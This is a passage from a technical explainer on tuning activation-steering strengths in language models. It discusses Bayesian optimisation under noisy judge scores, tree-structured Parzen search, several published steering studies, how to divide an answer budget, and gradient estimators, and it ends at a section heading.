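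They also used it on real systems at Facebook. In one experiment, they tuned seven compiler settings to reduce processor time on the company's servers without increasing peak memory use. The first 30 configurations were spread evenly over the search space, and the rule chose the other 70. The best configuration was the 83rd. Each test replayed a large sample of user traffic and had its own standard error, whereas a single graded answer is far noisier and has no standard error.

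Their method also handles limits on a second quantity, so it suits a floor on coherence. The experimenter fits one Gaussian process to the concept score and another to coherence, then multiplies the expected improvement in concept score by the probability that coherence meets the floor. A strength with an expected improvement of 0.05 and a 60% chance of meeting the floor gets 0.030, which is less than the 0.038 for a strength with 0.04 and a 95% chance. One rival method accepted a setting only if it met the limits with 99% probability. When measurements were noisy, often no setting qualified, and the method then ignored the main objective.

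Choosing one strength at a time prevents the model from generating answers in parallel. Noisy expected improvement can propose a batch of strengths by treating the scores of unfinished answers as unknown and sampling them from the posterior along with the other values. Letham and colleagues report about 10 seconds of computation per iteration, roughly as long as Gemma 2 2B needs to generate a 256-token answer, so batches are useful even on a small scale.

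### Confidence bounds and the final choice

With an upper confidence bound, the search doesn't need a value to beat. It tests the strength with the highest μ(α) + βu(α), where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. In the example, with β = 2, the bound is 1.3 for strength 7 and 1.1 for strength 11, so the search tests 7 again. With β = 5, it tests 11 instead.

Once the budget runs out, there is no reason to favour uncertain strengths, because no tests remain to resolve the uncertainty. Picking the strength with the highest observed score would be a poor choice. Single scores can take only five values, so several of the 140 answers will probably tie for first place, and some of them will come from strengths where most answers fail. The posterior mean accounts for failures at neighbouring strengths. Letham and colleagues describe two common choices, the point with the best posterior mean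 and the point with the best quantile, which works like a lower confidence bound, μ(α) − βu(α).

Suppose the estimates are 0.80 ± 0.08 at α = 7 and 0.82 ± 0.25 at α = 12. If the Gaussian process is right, α = 12 is slightly better on average. But an estimate that uncertain depends largely on the prior, which nobody chose with much care. The lower bound with β = 1 is 0.72 at α = 7 and 0.57 at α = 12, so using it means choosing α = 7, which seems wiser. With either choice, the posterior mean does not replace a test on fresh prompts.

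### Scores that are mostly zeros

The standard Gaussian process assumes normal noise with the same variance at every strength α, but steering scores take only a few values, many of them 0, and their spread changes with α.

The small number of possible scores does little harm, because the posterior mean is a weighted sum of scores, and sums of many discrete scores behave much like normal variables. A bigger problem is that the spread of scores changes with strength. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.17 at a strength where 2% of answers succeeded and 0.60 where half did. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3, one answer should move the estimate 76% of the way from the prior mean to the observed score at the first strength, and 20% at the second. A surrogate that assumes a standard deviation of 0.43 everywhere moves it 33% in both cases. Its estimate therefore changes too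 slowly at useless strengths and too much after single answers where the concept starts to appear.

Letham and colleagues' method allows a separate noise level for every measurement, but the user has to supply it. Estimating it from the scores at each strength is risky. If 10% of answers at a given strength succeed, ten answers will all score 0 about 35% of the time. The estimated noise is then zero, and the surrogate predicts with no uncertainty that the strength never works.

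A safer alternative is to model the success rate. The experimenter puts the Gaussian process on the log-odds that an answer scores above 0, and converts them to a probability q. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is q(1 − q), so the noise level follows from q and needs no separate estimate. Theory suggests that the log-odds of the concept rise fairly steadily with α, which a smooth kernel can represent well. However, the posterior no longer has an exact formula, and capturing how good the successful answers are requires a second model.

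### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to choose steering strengths with one answer per trial. Louapre wanted to make an open-source version of Golden Gate Claude, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the model and the Eiffel Tower as the topic. The first experiments steered with a single autoencoder feature from layer 15 of 32, the only feature in that layer that clearly represented the tower. The feature's direction had length 1, and its highest recorded activity was 4.77.

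Louapre divided the roughly 800 Alpaca-Eval instructions into two halves, one for tuning and one for the final test. To find a single strength, Louapre ran an ordinary sweep with 50 prompts, temperature 1.0 and answers of up to 256 tokens. A judge model, GPT-OSS, gave the three AxBench grades, and Louapre combined them using the harmonic mean.

Below α = 5, the model behaved as if unsteered. Between 5 and 10, the tower started to appear in the output, while fluency and relevance fell abruptly. At higher strengths even the concept grade fell, and the output became strings like "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little over half that layer's typical activation norm of about 15. Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activity would mean strengths of about 25 to 50 here, but anything above 20 nearly always produced gibberish.

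Even with 50 prompts per strength, the curve of harmonic means was very noisy. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, each point has a standard error of 0.085, or nearly a fifth of the best value of 0.45.

The final test used the other 400 prompts and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. It compared the steered model with the unsteered model, which had a system prompt requiring a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

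| | Sweep, α = 8.5 | Final test, α = 8.5 | Final test, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | about 0.75 | 1.03 | – |
| Relevance to the instruction | about 1.5 | 1.35 | – |
| Fluency | about 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Harmonic mean | about 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.67 |

Prompting scores better by about two standard deviations, well above the 0.14 standard deviations that Louapre calculates is significant with 400 answers each.

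The combined score barely changed between the sweep and the test, but the concept grade rose and fluency fell, as one would expect when answers can be twice as long. Different prompts and chance may explain some of the change.

### Clamping and generation settings

Louapre next tried clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. The model referred to the tower more often, with no loss on the other measures. This contradicts the AxBench result, and Louapre suggests the different model or concept may be responsible. Clamping might also counteract later features that suppress the tower, but Louapre didn't test this. The comparison used the strength that was best for adding, so if anything it underestimates clamping.

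The code that Hugging Face, Louapre's employer, released with a public demo shows one way to clamp. With v of length 1, it computes

$$h' = h + (\alpha - h\cdot v)\,v$$

The dot product h · v is the activation's component along v before the intervention. It can be negative, unlike the feature activity that Templeton and colleagues subtracted. At α = 8.5, the code adds 6.5 if h · v is 2 and 9.5 if it is −1, so the component along v is always 8.5 afterwards.

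The last changes before the search were lowering the temperature to 0.5 and adding a repetition penalty, which reduces the logits of tokens the model has already used. Fluency clearly improved, but the two changes were made together, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Wu and colleagues had decided against such a penalty in AxBench because ordinary users rarely set one.

### The search over two and eight features

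The tower still appeared much less often than Louapre wanted. Other layers contained features for the tower too, 19 in total across the seven layers with autoencoders. Perhaps each covers only part of the concept, and steering several at once would work better. Louapre kept the eight features in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. One search then covered two features, from layers 15 and 19, and another covered all eight.

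Activation norms in this model roughly equal the layer number, so the search divided each strength α by its layer number and varied this reduced strength between 0 and 1. On this scale, the best single strength was 8.5 / 15 = 0.57.

Each trial used one prompt and one sampled answer. Most trials were likely to score 0, which gives a search nothing to follow, so Louapre replaced zeros with a small penalty based on cheap measures of the text. With H for the harmonic mean, the score was

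$$s = \begin{cases} H & \text{if } H>0\\[2pt] -0.05\,\big(\lvert \text{surprise}-1.2\rvert + 3\times\text{repetition}\big) & \text{if } H=0\end{cases}$$

The constants 1.2 and 3 made the expression in brackets track the judge's average grade most closely. For example, a fluent answer that ignores the tower might have a surprise of 0.6 and a repetition of 0.02, and score −0.03. Gibberish with a surprise of 2.0 and a repetition of 0.6 would score −0.13. Weakening the steering then raises the score when the answers are gibberish, and strengthening it raises the score when they are too ordinary.

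The penalty is sensible, but it may have little effect on the surrogate. If the surrogate assumes noise of 0.43 everywhere, one answer of each kind moves the two estimates only about 0.03 apart. The real noise among failed answers is much smaller, so a surrogate with varying noise could learn far more from the same penalties.

The rest of the search worked as follows:

- The surrogate was a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. After every answer, the program chose its length scale and other settings again by maximising the marginal likelihood.
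- Noisy expected improvement chose the next setting. The software was the BoTorch library, which Balandat, Karrer and colleagues (2019), in *BoTorch*, introduced.
- Every fifth step, the program tested the best setting again. "Best" meant the best posterior mean, because the best observed score might be a lucky outlier. Noisy expected improvement would never have repeated a setting by itself.
- For the final choice, the program started from 500 random settings and moved each one uphill on the surrogate, towards a high estimate with low uncertainty. (The article describes this as going downhill, because its program minimised a cost.) It then grouped the end points that had reached the same peak and took the best group.

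The last step takes little compute because it only uses the surrogate. No new answers are needed until the final test, and the surrogate's gradient can be computed directly from the kernel.

The article doesn't give the number of trials in its searches, and Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* includes the steering code but no search script. The number matters because 50 trials would be very few for eight strengths, while several thousand might be plenty.

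Louapre also states that for very noisy functions, optimising single evaluations is more efficient than averaging several at each point. The study doesn't test this, because it includes no search with averaged scores for comparison.

### Redundant features or a failed search?

Both searches ended with scores only marginally higher than the single clamped feature's. Fluency and relevance rose a little, and the concept grade fell slightly. With 400 answers and a standard deviation of about 0.6, an unpaired comparison can't distinguish a gain of less than about 0.08 from chance, so even the direction of a marginal change is uncertain.

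The earlier changes probably helped much more. Louapre mentions that about 20% of prompts still got a zero on at least one grade. With plain addition at α = 8.5, at least 56% did, so the 20% presumably refers to an improved version. Every answer without a zero scores at least 1, so that version's average would be at least 0.8. An average of 0.8 would be nearly twice the original score but less than half of what prompting achieved.

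Louapre offers two explanations for the small gain from additional features. The features may be redundant, so that one alone has the same effect as all of them together, or the search may have missed the best setting.

The features in layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same texts, which suggests that they are redundant. The two-feature search also suggests this. Two strengths are few for Bayesian optimisation to tune, so if the second feature had added much, the search would have had a fair chance of finding it.

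With eight features, a failed search is much more plausible. If we assume the eight directions are perpendicular and ignore the growth of activations between layers, a random setting pushes the model by about 1.6 activation norms in total, nearly three times the best single push of 0.57. Only 1.6% of the search space keeps the total below 1 activation norm, compared with 79% for two features. Most of the space may therefore produce only gibberish.

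Expected improvement also becomes harder to maximise with more dimensions. Ament and colleagues show that its values and gradients can become so small that a computer rounds them to zero, and that more data and more dimensions make this worse. An optimiser that starts at a random setting then has no slope to follow, so its search for the next setting to test becomes random guessing. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found the same flattening in simulations with 100 data points. This hardly matters with one strength, because a program can calculate the expected improvement at a thousand strengths and take the best, but eight strengths have too many combinations for that.

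Ament and colleagues solve the problem by computing the logarithm of expected improvement directly. The logarithm has its maximum in the same place as expected improvement, but the logarithms of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ are about −46 and −69, which a computer can easily tell apart. BoTorch's documentation now strongly recommends the logarithmic version of noisy expected improvement over the version Louapre used.

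Clamping may have made the search even harder. In the demo's code, clamping a feature to 0 removes the activation's component along that feature's direction instead of leaving the activation unchanged. If two features point the same way, clamping the one in layer 15 to 8.5 and the one in layer 19 to 4 leaves a component of 4, so the later layer undoes about half of the steering. When features are added rather than clamped, setting seven of the eight strengths to 0 gives a single-feature setting, so the best eight-feature setting can't be worse than the best single feature. This isn't guaranteed if the search clamped features as the demo does.

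Redundancy is the more likely explanation for the two-feature result, and the eight-feature result is weak evidence about what eight features could do. Repeating the eight-feature search from several starting points would help distinguish the explanations. If the runs ended at different strengths but scored similarly on a few hundred fresh answers, the features would probably be interchangeable. If the scores differed widely, at least some of the searches would have failed.

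## Should a trial be one answer or an average over many prompts?

Louapre's search generated one answer at most of the settings it tested. Robertson and colleagues generated 100 answers at every setting and gave their search only the average score. An experimenter who can generate 500 answers could test 500 settings once each, 5 settings 100 times each, or something in between. Testing more settings makes each result less reliable, because the score of a single answer depends mostly on chance.

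### Freezing the prompts

One way to remove noise is to draw n prompts once and use the same ones in every trial. The search then maximises the average over those prompts,

$$\hat J_n(\alpha) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(\alpha)$$

where s_i(α) is the score of the answer to prompt i at strength α. With greedy decoding and a judge at temperature 0, no noise is left, and any optimiser for noise-free functions will work. All comparisons between strengths are also paired, because they share the prompts.

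The drawback is that the peak of this average depends on which prompts the experimenter happened to draw. More trials only locate that peak more exactly. Suppose each prompt has its own best strength α_i, and its score falls by 0.1(α − α_i)² away from it. The average over n prompts then peaks at the mean of their best strengths. If these vary between prompts with a standard deviation of τ, the chosen strength misses the true optimum by about τ/√n, which costs 0.1τ²/n on average. The score at the peak is also too high, by twice that amount. With τ = 2:

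| Frozen prompts | 5 | 12 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, one strength | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Overestimate of the score, one strength | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Expected loss, five strengths | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The last row assumes that each of the five strengths adds the same loss independently. A hundred prompts are plenty for choosing one strength, but a dozen are not many for choosing five, and running more trials doesn't change that.

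### 50 trials of 100 answers

Robertson and colleagues used a fixed set of 100 test questions for each concept. They applied their procedure, GRACE, to 20 concepts, such as "evil", "sycophantic" and "maritime", on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The vector at each layer is the average of 500 activation differences, which come from combining five pairs of opposite instructions with 100 other questions.

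The search chooses both a layer and a strength. With nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5 at every layer, there are about 560 combinations for Gemma 3 27B and over 700 for the Llama model. In each trial, the model greedily answers the 100 test questions at one combination, and the search receives the mean of the concept and coherence scores. Each search had 50 trials, or 5,000 answers, and Robertson and colleagues ran it with three random seeds.

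For some concepts, many neighbouring layers and strengths worked well, while for others a small change in either caused a steep drop in performance. Concepts whose direction varied more between questions tended to take more trials to optimise (rank correlation 0.37).

On Gemma 3 27B, the best layers ranged from 28 to 49 and the best strengths from 1.5 to 4.75. The standard list of strengths stops at 4.5, so the 4.75 must come from additional tests. Four of the 60 pairs of model and concept did best at 4.5 and might have done better with stronger steering. "Professional" scored above 92 on all three models, and its best setting was at layer 2 in one and layer 5 in another. Presumably the unsteered models already sound professional, so an intervention that barely changes anything scores well.

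### Tree-structured Parzen estimation

The optimiser in GRACE is tree-structured Parzen estimation, or TPE. A Gaussian process estimates the score at each setting. TPE works in the opposite direction and estimates which settings tend to produce good scores:

1. Test a few settings at random.
2. Rank all the trials so far and split them into a small good group, such as the best 10%, and the rest.
3. Estimate how the settings are distributed in each group. For a numerical parameter, put a small bump of probability at every tested value and add up the bumps, which gives a Parzen estimate. For a choice from a list, count how often each option occurs and smooth the counts.
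4. Draw a few dozen candidates from the distribution of the good group. Test the one with the highest ratio of its probability in the good group to its probability in the rest.
5. Add the new score and return to step 2.

Suppose layer 30 has a probability of 25% in the good group and 5% in the rest, and a strength of 3 has probabilities of 30% and 10%. The ratios are 5 and 3, and their product is 15. If layer 50 has probabilities of 2% and 6%, its ratio is 1/3, and the product for the same strength is 1, so the search chooses layer 30. Smoothing gives untested options some probability too, so the search continues to try them.

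"Tree-structured" refers to parameters that matter only when another parameter has a certain value, such as the strength of an optional second vector. GRACE has no such parameters. Standard TPE also handles each parameter separately, as in this example, so it can't learn that one layer needs stronger steering than another.

TPE suits precise averages much better than single answers. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in step 4 is proportional to the odds that a score at this setting is good:

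$$\frac{p_{\text{good}}(\alpha)}{p_{\text{rest}}(\alpha)} \;\propto\; \frac{P(\text{good score}\mid\alpha)}{1-P(\text{good score}\mid\alpha)}$$

With one answer per trial, TPE favours the strength most likely to produce an outstanding answer, even if that strength's average score is poor. Suppose every answer at strength 5 scores 1.2, while at strength 8 one answer in five scores 2 and the others score 0. If TPE counts a trial as good when it scores at least 1.5, only trials at strength 8 can qualify, although their average score is 0.4. Averaging each trial's score over 100 questions prevents this.

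### How much did the search save?

On Gemma 3 27B, TPE needed about 15 trials on average to beat a grid of 39 settings, which covered every fifth layer at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. But 8 of the 20 best settings for this model used strengths above 3, which the grid didn't include, so part of TPE's advantage may come from searching a better list of settings. A random search over the list TPE used would be a fairer comparison.

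Robertson and colleagues then shortened the list of layers before the search. At each layer, they measured how well the activation differences agree at the last token of the prompt:

$$A_\ell = \text{average of } \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) \text{ over all pairs of differences at layer } \ell$$

The cosine is 1 for two differences that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Computing A_ℓ doesn't require steered answers or a judge. The search then used only the 15 layers with the highest agreement.

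On average, this cut the trials needed to reach 95% of the search's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, which meant about 550 fewer answers. The final best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. The Llama model, which has the most layers, improved most, with 43% fewer trials and a final score 0.8 points higher.

The measure compares each search with its own best score, so a search that never finds a good setting can still reach 95% of its poor best quickly. This probably explains little of the average saving, since the final scores were nearly the same. A more practical problem is that an experimenter learns only at the end which trial reached 95%. Stopping after eight trials would often be too early, because the standard deviation between searches was also about eight trials.

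Leaving out layers lowered the final score by more than a point in 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, and by 10.8 points in the worst case. For the Golden Gate Bridge concept on Gemma 2 2B, the unrestricted search found its best settings at layers 24 and 25 and scored 53 to 59. The restricted search reached only 46 to 48 because neither layer was among the 15 it could use.

These failures occurred mostly where agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement over the response followed different patterns across the layers. Robertson and colleagues therefore check the correlation between the two patterns. If it is below 0.2, they search the top 15 layers by each measure, usually 20 to 25 layers in total. This cut the failures from eight to four. They measured this on the same 60 pairs that revealed the problem, so the threshold may work less well on new concepts.

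### The best scores use the search's own questions

Robertson and colleagues use 100 test questions that are separate from those used to build the vector, but they both optimise the score and report the best result on these same 100 questions. The best scores therefore have some selection bias. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 100 has a standard error of 1.5. If five settings are equally good and their scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

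That is small compared with the differences between concepts, and it largely cancels when one search is compared with another. It matters more when steering is compared with prompting. On Gemma 3 27B, the best steering setting beat the average of five prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts, but beat the best of the five for only 3. Using the best prompt gives prompting a selection advantage too, although steering still had many more settings to choose from, as well as three ways of building the vector.

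### Scoring probabilities instead of text

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, avoid generating text during the search. They combine several steering vectors to improve a model's performance on a task:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$$

For reasoning tasks, the five vectors represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. The search chooses a weight between −2 and 2 for each, and the program adds the resulting vector at nine or ten layers. Safety tasks use a second set of vectors, for concepts such as fairness and honesty.

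The search uses a few examples with known answers, some of which the unsteered model gets right and some wrong. Its objective is

$$F(\alpha) = \sum_{\text{wrong}} \log\frac{p_\alpha(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} \;-\; \sum_{\text{right}} \big(20\,[\text{now wrong}] + 10\,[\text{less confident}]\big)$$

where y is the correct answer and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An example counts as less confident if the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one shrinks by more than a small tolerance. Han and colleagues give 20 and 10 as example penalties, and 1 to 3 as the typical gain from fixing one error.

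If six wrong answers each improve by 2, the gain is 12. If one correct answer also loses confidence, the total falls to 2. If that answer becomes wrong, it usually triggers both penalties, and the total falls to −18. The search therefore avoids weights that break existing answers, even if they fix several others.

Each run makes 400 queries. The first 50 are spread over the whole range, and a Gaussian process with ordinary expected improvement chooses the other 350. The baselines use 12 examples, balanced between right and wrong, and the method presumably uses the same number for each query. If so, a run evaluates 4,800 examples, but each takes only one pass through the model. On Gemma 2 2B, reading a prompt takes about as long as generating one token, so the whole search would take about as long as generating 38 answers of 128 tokens.

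The steered model did better than the unsteered one in all 27 combinations of nine tasks and three models. The average improvement was 4.6 points, or 8.2% in relative terms. A few very large gains raised that average, and the median was 2.7 points. Mistral 7B's score for refusing unsafe requests rose from 49.7 to 79.2, and Llama 3.1 8B's on a code task rose from 59.1 to 72.3. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 0.2 points on logic.

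### Little noise, but few examples

Han and colleagues compute their objective directly from the model's probabilities, without a judge, so it has essentially no sampling noise. Ordinary expected improvement is therefore a reasonable choice, although the penalties cause jumps in the objective, which a Gaussian process models as fairly smooth.

The remaining error comes from the examples. Suppose some combination of weights breaks 10% of the answers that the model used to get right. With six such examples, there is a 53% chance that none of them breaks, in which case the score doesn't penalise the combination. With 50 examples, the chance is 0.5%. Trying 400 combinations makes this worse, since the search will favour those that happen not to break these six.

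Han and colleagues warn that maximising accuracy on a few examples risks overfitting. One of their baselines illustrates this risk: it tries each vector alone at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and keeps whichever of these 20 settings scores best on the 12 examples. In 11 of the 27 combinations, the chosen setting did worse on the full task than no steering. The baseline also can't choose a strength of zero, so it has to steer even when steering hurts.

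Their own method never fell below the unsteered model on average, which suggests that the penalties help. It also had more vectors to combine, a wider range and 20 times as many queries, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement. Some results still varied a lot between runs. The 4.7-point gain on logic with the Llama model had a standard deviation of 3.6 over five runs.

The approach needs tasks with a known correct answer. A lighthouse vector has none, because countless different texts could mention a lighthouse well.

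### When is a repeat better than a new strength?

A more general theory of replication applies to sampled answers, where a repeat means another answer at the same strength, normally to a new prompt.

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Replication or exploration?* that a Gaussian process with known settings makes the same predictions from one average per strength as from all the individual scores, as long as it accounts for how many scores each average contains. Using averages takes less computation because the work in the main step grows with the cube of the number of data points. That step takes about 16,000 times less work with 20 averages of 25 answers than with 500 single scores. The spread among repeats also gives a direct estimate of the noise at that strength.

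The harder question is where the next answer should go. Binois and colleagues choose the strength that most reduces the total uncertainty about the curve. Their criterion is equivalent to maximising

$$\text{reduction}(\alpha) = \frac{\int c(\alpha,t)^2\,dt}{u^2(\alpha)+\sigma^2(\alpha)}$$

Here c(α, t) is the posterior covariance between the expected scores at α and t, u²(α) is the current variance of the estimate, and σ²(α) is the noise variance of one answer. A test is useful if it gives a lot of information about other strengths and has little noise.

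The formula applies to both old and new strengths, and repeating an old strength is best if it gives a larger reduction than every new one. Binois and colleagues prove that this happens when the noise at the new strengths is above a certain threshold. If the noise is the same everywhere, an exact repeat is best mostly at the ends of the interval, because elsewhere some new strength is usually at least slightly better.

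Their experiments show how much this depends on the noise:

- In a one-dimensional example with 500 runs, one of the two most accurate designs used only 60 different locations and repeated some of them up to 30 times.
- In a noisy simulation of an epidemic, also with 500 runs, designs with many and few repeats had almost the same prediction error. Frequent repeats reduced the computing time from 812 seconds to under 300.
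- In an inventory simulation with a clearer signal, the designs with fewer repeats were more accurate. A rule that aimed for five runs per location explored far too little.

Steering scores are more like the epidemic than the inventory. However, Binois and colleagues want an accurate estimate of the whole curve, while someone choosing a strength needs accuracy only around the peak, so a few answers are enough at strengths that produce gibberish.

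### Telling the surrogate which prompt it was

So far, a difference between prompts has counted as noise. The surrogate could use it as information instead. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expensive Integrands*, study targets that average over conditions:

$$J(\alpha) = \sum_x D(x)\,F(\alpha, x)$$

For steering, F(α, x) is the expected score for prompt x at strength α. One way to optimise the average of F over prompts is to evaluate every prompt in each trial, as GRACE does with its 100 questions. This wastes effort when the first few results already show that the setting is bad. Another is to draw prompts at random and treat their effect as noise, which ignores the information available about each prompt. A third is to model F itself and choose the strength and the prompt together.

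Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2013), in *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, take the third route by treating each condition as a separate but related task. The surrogate's kernel is a product:

$$k\big((\alpha,x),(\alpha',x')\big) = k_{\text{strength}}(\alpha,\alpha')\times B_{x,x'}$$

B_{x,x'} measures how closely the scores of prompts x and x' vary together. If it is high, an answer about bakeries at α = 6 also improves the estimate for coffee stains at α = 6. For 100 prompts, B has 5,050 different entries, which is too many to determine from 500 answers. An experimenter would have to simplify B, for instance by assuming the same covariance for every pair of prompts.

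Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier's method picks the pair of setting and condition that is expected to improve the final choice most. They compared it with Swersky and colleagues' method and with a search that always evaluates every condition. The comparison used two machine-learning models, and the target was the average error over five parts of a dataset, with each part as one condition. For the same number of tests, the two methods that tested one part at a time did better than the search that tested all five. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing trial sizes, but it had only five conditions, and they were very similar.

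The multi-task approach did badly when there were many conditions. In a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system, it had to treat 181 levels of demand as separate tasks. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier instead treated demand as a number, so that the surrogate could predict similar results for similar levels of demand, and quickly found a good distribution of bikes.

A steering search could also describe each prompt with a number, such as the probability the unsteered model gives to words linked to the concept. In simulated problems, Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier found that modelling the condition helps most when its effect is large and varies smoothly. The advantage was up to tenfold on their measure, but the simpler method did better in a few cases.

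The possible benefit for steering is smaller. In the invented example with three sources of noise, differences between prompts made up 49% of the variance, so a perfect description of the prompt would reduce the number of answers needed by at most about half. A single number will be a far from perfect description, so it would save fewer.

Tasks can also be quick and slow versions of the same test. *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* uses a small dataset to explore settings for a large one, and its algorithm chooses which dataset to query by the information gained per unit of computing time. According to *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019), this worked well for tuning with reduced datasets. In steering, short answers could be the quick task and long answers the slow one. The surrogate could then estimate how far the curves for the two tasks differ,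 instead of assuming they have the same peak.

### Dividing 500 answers

Take one strength between 0 and 12, a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.43. Suppose the experimenter spreads the trials evenly and uses a new prompt for each answer. The table shows how uncertain the surrogate remains halfway between two tested strengths, for a broad curve with a length scale of 2 and a narrow one with a length scale of 0.5:

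| Division | Gap between strengths | Broad curve | Narrow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trials of 1 answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20 trials of 25 answers | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 trials of 100 answers | 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

For the broad curve, 500 single answers and 20 averages are equally good. Five precise averages are worse, because the surrogate's estimates between them are uncertain. For the narrow curve, five averages leave the uncertainty at its starting value of 0.30, so the search could miss the peak.

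These figures are for an experimenter who knows the length scale and the noise. A surrogate fitted badly to 500 single scores may show a narrow peak that is only noise. Averages of 25 scores have a standard error of 0.09, and the experimenter can check them by eye, which is a good reason to prefer 20 trials when the curve is broad.

Fewer rounds are also faster. With Gemma 2 2B and noisy expected improvement, running 500 trials one after another would take about 2.6 hours, excluding grading, while twenty rounds of 25 parallel answers would take about 23 minutes. But a batch of 25 different strengths takes as long as 25 answers at one strength and covers more of the curve.

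Parallel hardware is therefore a reason to use batches. Repeating tests at the same setting helps when each new setting takes a fixed amount of time to prepare. If that time is one minute, preparation alone takes over 8 hours for 500 settings, compared with 20 minutes for 20 settings. This rarely matters for steering strengths, because changing α in a running program is almost instant. It could matter if each setting needs a newly built vector or a person to start the test.

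Large averages are less attractive when there are several strengths to choose. With five strengths, testing just a low and a high value of each takes 32 combinations, which is too many for 20 trials. Single-answer trials can at least rule out the regions that produce gibberish, because scores there have little noise.

Averaging each trial over many prompts is better when the optimiser has no model of noise, as with TPE or plain bisection, or when the target is a property of many answers, such as a quantile over prompts. It also makes sense if the deployed model decodes greedily, because the result at one strength then predicts results at nearby strengths less well.

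The number of answers per trial can also vary during the search, as in successive halving. If 30 of GRACE's 50 trials were clearly hopeless after 10 answers, stopping them there would save 2,700 of the 5,000 answers, which could be used to compare the best few settings. To choose one strength with 500 answers, a sensible plan is to use about 300 for trials of one or a few answers across the interval and the other 200 to compare two or three finalists on the same new prompts.

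Louapre, Robertson and colleagues, and Han and colleagues each used only one trial size, and their models and targets differed, so comparing their results doesn't show which size is best. It is unclear whether anyone has directly compared trial sizes for steering. A test could run the same search 20 times with 1 answer per trial and 20 times with 25 answers per trial, giving each run 500 answers, and then score each run's chosen strength on 300 fresh prompts. At GRACE's speed for Gemma 3 27B, the 32,000 answers would take about 24 GPU-hours.

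## When can gradients or a formula replace the search?

Every search so far treats the steered model as a black box. But someone who can add a vector to a model's activations usually has its weights too, and so can compute derivatives. Derivatives allow several shortcuts, although most replace the search over α with a search over some other number.

### What exactly has no derivative

A sampled answer and its grade change only in jumps as α varies, so they have no useful derivative with respect to α, but the probability of a particular answer does. Once the model has generated the answer "The Lamp Room", the experimenter can feed it back through the model and compute its probability at α = 6 and how that probability changes with α.

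This is enough to find the slope of J. Since α affects the expected score only through these probabilities, the grades are constants in the derivative:

$$J'(\alpha)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y s(x,y)\,\frac{d\,p_\alpha(y\mid x)}{d\alpha}$$

The sum covers every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly. But the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over answers that the model actually generates:

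$$J'(\alpha)=\mathbb E\big[\,s(x,y)\,\psi(x,y)\,\big],\qquad \psi(x,y)=\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\sum_t \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is the policy-gradient estimator, also known as REINFORCE. The experimenter generates an answer at α, has the judge grade it, computes ψ and multiplies the grade by ψ. If answers that become more likely with stronger steering tend to score well, the average of these products is positive and α should go up.

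Computing ψ takes one forward and one backward pass over the finished text, which is little work compared with generating it token by token. With a single strength, the experimenter can skip the backward pass by computing the log-probability of the same text at α + 0.01 and α − 0.01 and dividing the difference by 0.02. Because the text is fixed, this comparison has no sampling noise.

### Baselines

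In the four-token bakery example, ψ is the token's M (2, 1, 0 or −1) minus the current average M̄(α), which is 0.09 at α = 1. With a score of 1 for either lighthouse token, the estimator gives:

| Token | Probability | Score | ψ | Score × ψ | (Score − 0.22) × ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beacon" | 9% | 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.48 |
| "harbour" | 13% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| "shop" | 55% | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
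| "bread" | 23% | 0 | −1.09 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The last column subtracts a baseline, here the average score. This leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and ψ therefore averages zero, but it reduces the variance by 46% in this example. The answer "bread" scores 0, so it would contribute nothing without a baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes its score negative, and because stronger steering makes "bread" rarer, it becomes a reason to steer harder.

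The average score is unknown in practice, so Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, generate several answers to the same prompt and use the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each one. If four answers score 1.5, 0, 0 and 1.2, the first has a baseline of 0.4 and counts as +1.1, and the others count as −0.9, −0.9 and +0.7. The average excludes the answer's own score because a baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to. Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty between prompts.

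### When does it beat finite differences?

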